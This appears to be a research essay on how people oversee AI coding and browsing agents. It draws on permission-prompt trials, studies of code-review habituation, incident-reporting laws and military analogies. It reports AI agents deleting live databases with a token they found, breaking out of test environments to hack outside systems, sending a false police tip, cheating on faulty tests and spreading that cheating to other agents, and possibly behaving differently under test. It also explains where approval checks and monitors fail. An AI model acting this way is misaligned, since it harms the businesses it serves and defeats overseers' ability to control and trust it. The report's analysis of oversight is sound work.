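| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

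Adding the testers to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it let through. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. The testers' decline looks like habituation, the loss of attention that comes from many harmless requests. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached 50 prompts more often, which would explain some of the decline.

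One reason to be careful with these results is that Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that came out ahead. Another is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have clicked more freely than they would on a real project, although people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Even if developers on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 41 per cent, less than half the check's rate.

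A catch rate also does not measure false alarms. A check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but would be useless. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands its check would have blocked in the trial.

People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code users reject 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans come up much less often, and users have to read them to know what the agent will do. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the higher rate does not prove that they would notice a dangerous step.

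### The new default

Many users had already stopped approving each action. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without their approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off. So for many people, the automated check replaced very little human checking.

Anthropic announced on 7 August that the check would become the default a week later for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans. People who had chosen another setting could keep it. Large organisations still had to turn the check on themselves, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. In late October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

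The check screens for actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. In one case inside Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the attempt, and Claude asked what to do.

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. As Bainbridge warned, people then get the hardest cases after long periods with little to decide. People who see fewer prompts may read each one more carefully, but Anthropic did not test this in its trial. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

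Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model graded any harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for turned up in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check.

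Users chose their own method, so those who chose the automated check may have been more skilled or had safer tasks. The percentages also depend on which sessions the software flagged. If it flagged one in 100 manual sessions but three in 100 automated ones, serious harm would have occurred in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 10,000 automated ones, which would reverse the result. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates.

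In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that it still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. That approach depends less on anyone's attention, but it also prevents agents from doing useful work such as repairing a live database.

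OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor have added similar automatic review modes. Cursor reports that its check blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it examines, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7 per cent of chats in this mode. These figures suggest that such checks let most work proceed, but they do not show how many of the blocks were correct.

### Do code reviewers become less careful?

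A permission prompt covers one action, and a person may have only seconds to consider it. Code review is slower, and lets a person read the whole change an agent proposes to a shared software project before accepting it.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' code in public projects over seven months in 2025. The reviews came from 400 people who had each reviewed agents' work at least ten times. When the reviews were ranked by the reviewer's experience at the time, reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of the proposals in the least experienced tenth and 42.4 per cent in the most experienced tenth. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict.

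A more cautious comparison splits each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half to 36.8 per cent in the later half. About half of the reviewers approved more often in the later half, and 28 per cent approved less often.

Reviewers also left fewer comments on particular lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most.

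Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents' code deserved more trust. They may have had too much work, since the median time before they submitted a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have become used to approving. The researchers favour the last explanation, because they think reviewers who had only gained trust would still have inspected the code as closely as before.

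The comments do not settle this, because reviewers also write less when they find fewer faults. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the researchers did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. They found that proposals had not become smaller, so the change is unlikely to be due to easier reviews. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general either, because approvals of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June.

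Anthropic's trial avoids part of this difficulty. Testers approved more of the planted commands later in a session, and a better agent could not be the reason, because the commands were dangerous whenever they appeared. But the trial covered single sessions, while the code reviews covered months, so the trial is only indirect evidence of habituation among code reviewers.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, taking a second look at work that follows a long run of approvals, and showing people how their approval rates have changed alongside the defects found later. The defect figures would be the most useful, since they could show whether the extra trust was justified.

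### Would clearer information help?

People may miss agents' errors because the agents show them too much information. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), using a web-browsing agent that lists each step it takes.

Twelve people used the agent for several tasks, including working out whether a family would save money with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed.

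The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the agent's work. People who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time. Those who saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions did so 65 per cent of the time. The two formats were tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Developers who treat a plan as a record of the work could make the same mistake.

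In the final test, the researchers gave another group of twelve people a new display built around the requirements and assumptions. The group found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but a display that saves time while making people more confident in their mistakes could make supervision worse.

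### One fly for the whole group

Sometimes an agent gets the right answer by an unacceptable method. *The Oversight Fallacy*, which Passi and Singh wrote for the research institute Data & Society, describes how this happened in a computational biology laboratory. Passi had also worked on the interviews with developers, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

The laboratory gave agents routine research tasks to test whether they could do them properly. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used the data from one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the error only when they examined how the agent had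 reached its answer.

With a different fly, the same method could have given a badly wrong result. Checking the final number could not reveal this, but checking the method takes much longer. Passi and Singh give the example of five agents that worked together to find the two American cities farthest apart from west to east where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Most people would expect to check the answer to such a question in a few minutes.

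The biologists had a quicker method for some tasks. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so a graph of both could show at a glance whether the agent was using sensible data. However, the graph would still look right if the agent's labels were off by one video frame.

Passi and Singh argue that supervisors need to know what an agent can do, see what it is doing, control it and step in when it fails. In their view, companies tend to give users a pause button but too little information to know when to press it. The user may then take the blame for a failure that the agent's designers or the user's employer made hard to prevent. They want designers to make an agent's work easier to inspect, and employers to give supervisors enough time, training and authority. They also want organisations to be able to obtain the records of an incident and have an independent reviewer examine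 them.

These demands are sensible, but meeting them reduces the savings that make agents attractive. An employer who gives staff half an hour to check every answer may find it cheaper to do the work without an agent.

### Approval in government offices

Public bodies often rely on specialists to approve new technology. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from federal, state and local agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. The officials' organisations had separate units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity, and these units could veto a project.

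Officials consulted these units when they started a project, used a new kind of data or added a feature. Supervision generally ended once they had approval. This can work for software that does the same thing every day, but an agent may combine data or use a tool in a new way without triggering another review. Richard and colleagues identified the same gap in military testing.

The specialists' power to veto projects had another drawback. Some officials said they narrowed projects before showing them to the specialists. That could be useful caution, but it could also mean the specialists never heard about the most difficult ideas.

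Schmitz and colleagues recommend giving the departments that use the agents more responsibility for supervising them, with central coordination. Those departments know the work best, but the officials interviewed for the study said that staff outside the digital units often lacked technical skills and already had too much to do. The researchers found the six officials through an AI course that one of them coordinated, so the interviews cannot show how common these problems are.

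### What official frameworks expect of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, but most of the organisations covered do not have to follow them yet. According to Dhanorkar and colleagues, the people who oversee these systems must be able to understand the systems' limitations and detect anomalies. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among the duties that lawmakers agreed to postpone. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the date for one large group of systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Most coding agents probably fall outside these rules.

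In early 2026, the US standards institute, NIST, was still asking for suggestions on how people should supervise agents, with a deadline of 9 March, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand jointly published guidance on adopting agents carefully (CISA 2026).

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has published some of the most detailed advice. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for unusual behaviour and for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For the riskiest actions, an organisation can require the approver to give written reasons. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should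 refuse it by default.

The Chinese company Tencent takes a similar approach with its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files without asking. Permission to edit them lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. The agent explains complicated commands in plain language, and it may ask again if a command the user has already allowed looks suspicious. Fewer prompts should make users less likely to approve them out of habit, but one careless permanent approval can affect the agent's later work throughout that project.

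IMDA also wants organisations to check the people who approve agents' actions. It suggests training them to recognise common failures, then tracking how often they reject or change an action and how long they take. Few rejections or very quick responses may mean that someone is approving without reading.

But a low rejection rate is as ambiguous here as it is when officers approve a military agent's recommendations, and response times can mislead too. The code reviewers took more than three times as long to respond in their later reviews, which could be mistaken for greater care, but they probably spent much of that time on other work. Planting a harmless copy of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did, would test reviewers' care more directly.

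## What does the military record predict about AI agents, and where does the comparison fail?

The table lists six predictions about supervising AI agents, each based on one or two of the military cases. All six could prove wrong. The cases are few, and historians remember them because something went unusually well or badly. Anyone who draws lessons from them in late 2026 also knows some of what has happened with agents, so evidence from the next few years will test the predictions more fairly.

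| Prediction | Military case | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Early oversight copies the nearest older procedure and changes once someone measures it | The mitrailleuse, placed like a field gun; the RAF's filter room, reorganised after scientists tested it | Organisations keep borrowed procedures for years after tests show that they fail |
| Users work out methods years before written standards appear | US shipboard radar | Detailed standards stay within a few months of users' methods |
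| Someone gets the job of sorting what agents report | The evaluator in a ship's combat information center | Organisations run many agents for years without such a job and miss no more faults than others |
| Firm limits on irreversible actions follow accidents | Patriot's firing rules after the 2003 shootdowns | Most such limits turn out to be older than any serious accident |
| Faults surface late where the maker controls the tests | The Mark 14 torpedo | Faults stay hidden just as long when outsiders run the tests |
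| Cutting older skills early leaves no fallback | British armour, as Kuo describes it | Organisations that cut those skills recover from failures as fast as those that kept them |

### Rules borrowed from cybersecurity

Borrowing is easiest to see in incident response, which means detecting a failure, stopping it and finding out what happened. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes a US government plan to add AI to its "existing incident response doctrine". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) offers developers ten voluntary practices for training and testing advanced agents. These practices build on older federal guidance for cyberattacks.

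Much of the older guidance still fits, because a company has to keep evidence, stop the activity and warn the people affected whether it faces a cyberattack or a misbehaving agent. But the computer system is the victim in a cyberattack, while a misbehaving agent is the source of the trouble, so the agencies defined a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. Japan's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, adds that older frameworks do not deal adequately with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe, and that a company that cannot tell how far a failure extends may shut down far more than it needs to.

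The best evidence that measurement changes a borrowed procedure is Anthropic's trial of permission prompts. After the trial, the company made its automated check the default. But it had already built the check, so the trial may have justified a change the company wanted anyway. The military record is mixed too. Fighter Command acted on its scientists' measurements, but supporters of the tank explained away exercises with unfavorable results. Measurement seems to work best when the people doing it can change the procedure themselves or persuade those who can.

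Written advice on agents has arrived faster than the radar case would suggest. Developers were writing their own standing instructions for agents by the summer of 2025, and Singapore's framework followed in 2026. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) cite an international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, on ensuring that people can oversee an AI system in operation, but they also drew on the views of 23 experts and found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents. The length of the delay depends on which document you count, as it did with tanks.

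### What companies have to report

The US Navy could collect accident reports from its own squadrons. With an AI agent, the developer, the business using it and the people it harms usually belong to different organisations, so governments have had to decide who must report incidents to whom. The table draws on *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). "Frontier" models are the most powerful ones.

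| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers of frontier models | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm; also some dangerous deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York and Illinois, from the start of 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
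| EU, general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | Serious incidents, such as deaths or serious harm to property | Without undue delay |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

These definitions leave out most of what has gone wrong so far. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident fell below their threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout has clearly met the American states' definition. OpenAI reported the hack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the hack.

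Incident reports can contain little detail. In California a developer must give the date and nature of the incident and state whether a frontier model was involved, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). An investigator would need far more to work out why an agent went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. Pustozerova and colleagues would add a record of what the agent read from and wrote to its memory. They also warn that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises a slow-moving attack.

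Outsiders will learn little from the state schemes. California and New York both exempt the reports from their public records laws (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains New York's exemption). California will publish a summary from 2027, but Johnson (2025) reports that the summary will not identify the models. Secrecy may make companies more candid, but a business choosing an agent cannot learn from the reports which ones have failed.

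Naval aviators could read about one another's near misses in *Approach*, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI. The federal agencies opened a voluntary channel for reporting them in October. GovAI wants to make such reports compulsory and to test legal protection for companies that report early. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that reporting is difficult because a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, can be used to sue the company as well as to prevent another failure.

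The American laws also target the developers of the largest models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. The state laws do not require a report when an agent wrecks a small company's records without injuring anyone.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, Jeremy Crane, the founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, had a coding agent doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. The agent ran in Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token it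 had found in an unrelated file.

The deleted volume held PocketOS's live database. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Particle News reports that rental firms had to reconstruct their bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's side. Crane's token gave access to everything in his account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Within days of the accident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to programs as well. It also began to delay the deletion of backups, and it says PocketOS got all its data back.

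The delay works even if the agent shows poor judgement and nobody reads a prompt. But someone has to notice the mistake within two days, which is easy when a company's whole database disappears and much harder when an agent deletes one old file. The rule can also confuse people. That summer one customer, meirelon, saw deleted volumes still on a list, assumed the commands had failed and kept repeating them (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*).

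PocketOS fits the prediction that firm limits follow accidents, but Railway closed the gap only after one of its own customers lost data, despite earlier accidents at other companies. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). In March 2026, Claude Code deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Railway's rule also covers only data held at Railway, so it would not have helped the developer in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, who blames Claude Code for that loss.

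Safeguards do not always require an accident first. Railway had already thought of the delay, and Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons after a congressional inspection. Singapore advised human approval for irreversible actions without waiting for a particular disaster. The prediction may therefore describe individual companies better than it describes regulators.

The deletions also show the value of a fallback. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he could not restore his database. He tried anyway and succeeded, according to Vanlightly's *Remediation*. PocketOS's customers could rebuild their bookings because other records survived and people could still do the work by hand. But nobody in these cases had given up an older skill, so the cases do not show what happens when people do. The British army neglected its older methods for years before the war in the desert exposed the damage.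 A company that replaced experienced staff with agents in 2025 may likewise not have had its first serious failure yet.

### Who sorts the alerts?

The evaluator on a warship decided which of many reports the captain needed to hear. AI companies now have a similar problem, because automated monitors produce more alerts than people can easily check. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's monitors flagged faults in its training environments, the practice tasks its models learn from. A person had to rule on each flagged environment, and faults began to arrive faster than staff could deal with them. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reviewers dismissed some valid flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

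People are therefore already doing this work, but not as a separate job. Army Cyber Command's governance board decides which tasks agents may do alone, and under the October federal practices, developers should prepare their staff for incidents. Neither is quite the same as having someone on duty who sorts reports all day and knows enough to recognise the important ones.

Attending a course such as the Pentagon's also doesn't show that someone can spot a bad recommendation. Planted errors, like those in Anthropic's trial, would be a better test. In the Navy, about a year passed between Wylie's improvised post on *Fletcher* and the school he ran in the combat zone, and the standard manual took longer still. The end of 2026 is probably too early to expect a settled profession of supervising agents.

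### Faults that took months to find

In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic found out in August. According to SecurityWeek, the company had already scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three other break-ins, but it had missed a separate batch of transcripts. It found that batch while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation investigating the incidents.

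As with the Mark 14 torpedo, the evidence existed and the maker decided how closely to look at it. Anthropic says it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests were over. Another of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

But the case against makers' own tests is incomplete. The first three break-ins that Anthropic found happened in an outside company's test environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic discovered them itself, after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search. A company that searches its old records thoroughly will announce more late discoveries than one that never looks.

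Late disclosure is a different problem from late discovery. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Testing the prediction would require comparing how long it took to discover faults in tests run by makers and in tests run by outsiders, regardless of who announced them.

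### Ten generations in forty months

The US Navy issued its first radar bulletin in March 1942 and the standard manual in July 1945, 40 months later. If a developer released a new model every four months, its agents would go through ten generations in that time. That pace is plausible, given that Anthropic ran safety tests on four successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8, in the summer of 2026. When the company discovered the January break-in by Opus 4.6, it already had two later versions.

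With such rapid change, detailed standards will probably lag behind practice, because advice about one model's weaknesses may not apply to the next. Measurements also go out of date sooner. Firm limits last longer, since Railway's delay applies to any model that tries to delete a volume, much as the Navy's requirement for a combat information center remained in force after several kinds of radar had been replaced.

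Testing an agent is also harder than testing a torpedo, because an agent can respond to signs that it is in a test. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, the models seem to have mistaken the real internet for a simulation. Testers had told them that their surroundings were simulated, and they may have explained away evidence that this was wrong. Anthropic had not finished its investigation when it published this account. If agents behave differently in tests, faults will surface later, and having an outsider run the tests will help less than Lockwood's net did, because an agent can react to an outsider's test too.

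Users also have less control over agents than crews had over their equipment. Lockwood's submariners made their own lighter firing pins, but few businesses can retrain the model they use. In an experiment that shows how much training can matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

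A customer could not inspect such training, which supports the prediction that faults surface late when the maker controls the tests. This lack of access also limits users' own methods, because users can work around a fault but only the vendor can remove it. But a vendor can correct a model for all its customers at once, whereas the Navy had to modify its torpedoes one by one.

### When one agent cheats

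Ships' crews copied one another's good ideas, but agents can also copy bad ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Their instructions were to report any task they could not complete and not to use tricks to pass the tests. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

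Rejecting a cheat often failed to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Early warnings worked better. When the record did not show whether work had been accepted, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to two. But when the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

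The experiments differed from most software projects because honest work always failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was the only example of code that passed. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and 14 of the 17 used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. The habit also did not always last. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated.

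Even so, the results make sorting agents' reports look more important. The RAF's filter room kept unreliable tracks off the plotting tables, and a team of agents may similarly need someone to keep rejected work out of the shared record. Vaid suggests studying this in future research and, in the meantime, recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

The results also suggest that good standards do not always grow out of users' practice. German divisions on the Somme passed their methods directly to neighbouring divisions, which risked spreading bad ones. Agents can share methods within minutes, and the most popular method in their record may be a way of cheating.

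### Cheap tests and machine supervisors

In the opening stage of the Biggin Hill trials, officers flew 28 interceptions. Vaid's experiments used 20,111 agents, and Vaid could repeat a task while changing only one sentence of the instructions. Agents also leave written records, so Anthropic could search 141,000 transcripts for break-ins, while the US Navy had no comparable records for torpedoes that disappeared at sea.

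Plentiful feedback weakens the predictions that depend on slow learning. Companies could find faults sooner than the Bureau of Ordnance did, and could revise written standards more often than the Navy revised its radar manual. But tests that are easy to run work best for measuring what agents do often, in situations someone has thought to simulate. They help less with a rare and serious action like the deletion at PocketOS. Records are also useful only if someone looks at them, as the seven-month delay over the January break-in shows.

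Machines can do some of the review, as Anthropic's automated check already does. Since the July disclosures, the company has also added a monitor that watches for agents trying to escape from a test. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If such systems work well, other machines may do most of the sorting of agents' reports, and the prediction that people will do it could be wrong.

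Automated monitoring would not remove the need for people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Automated monitoring also makes the warning about older skills more relevant, because people who rarely read an agent's work may lose their skill at judging it, as Patriot's officers lost their skill at tracking aircraft.
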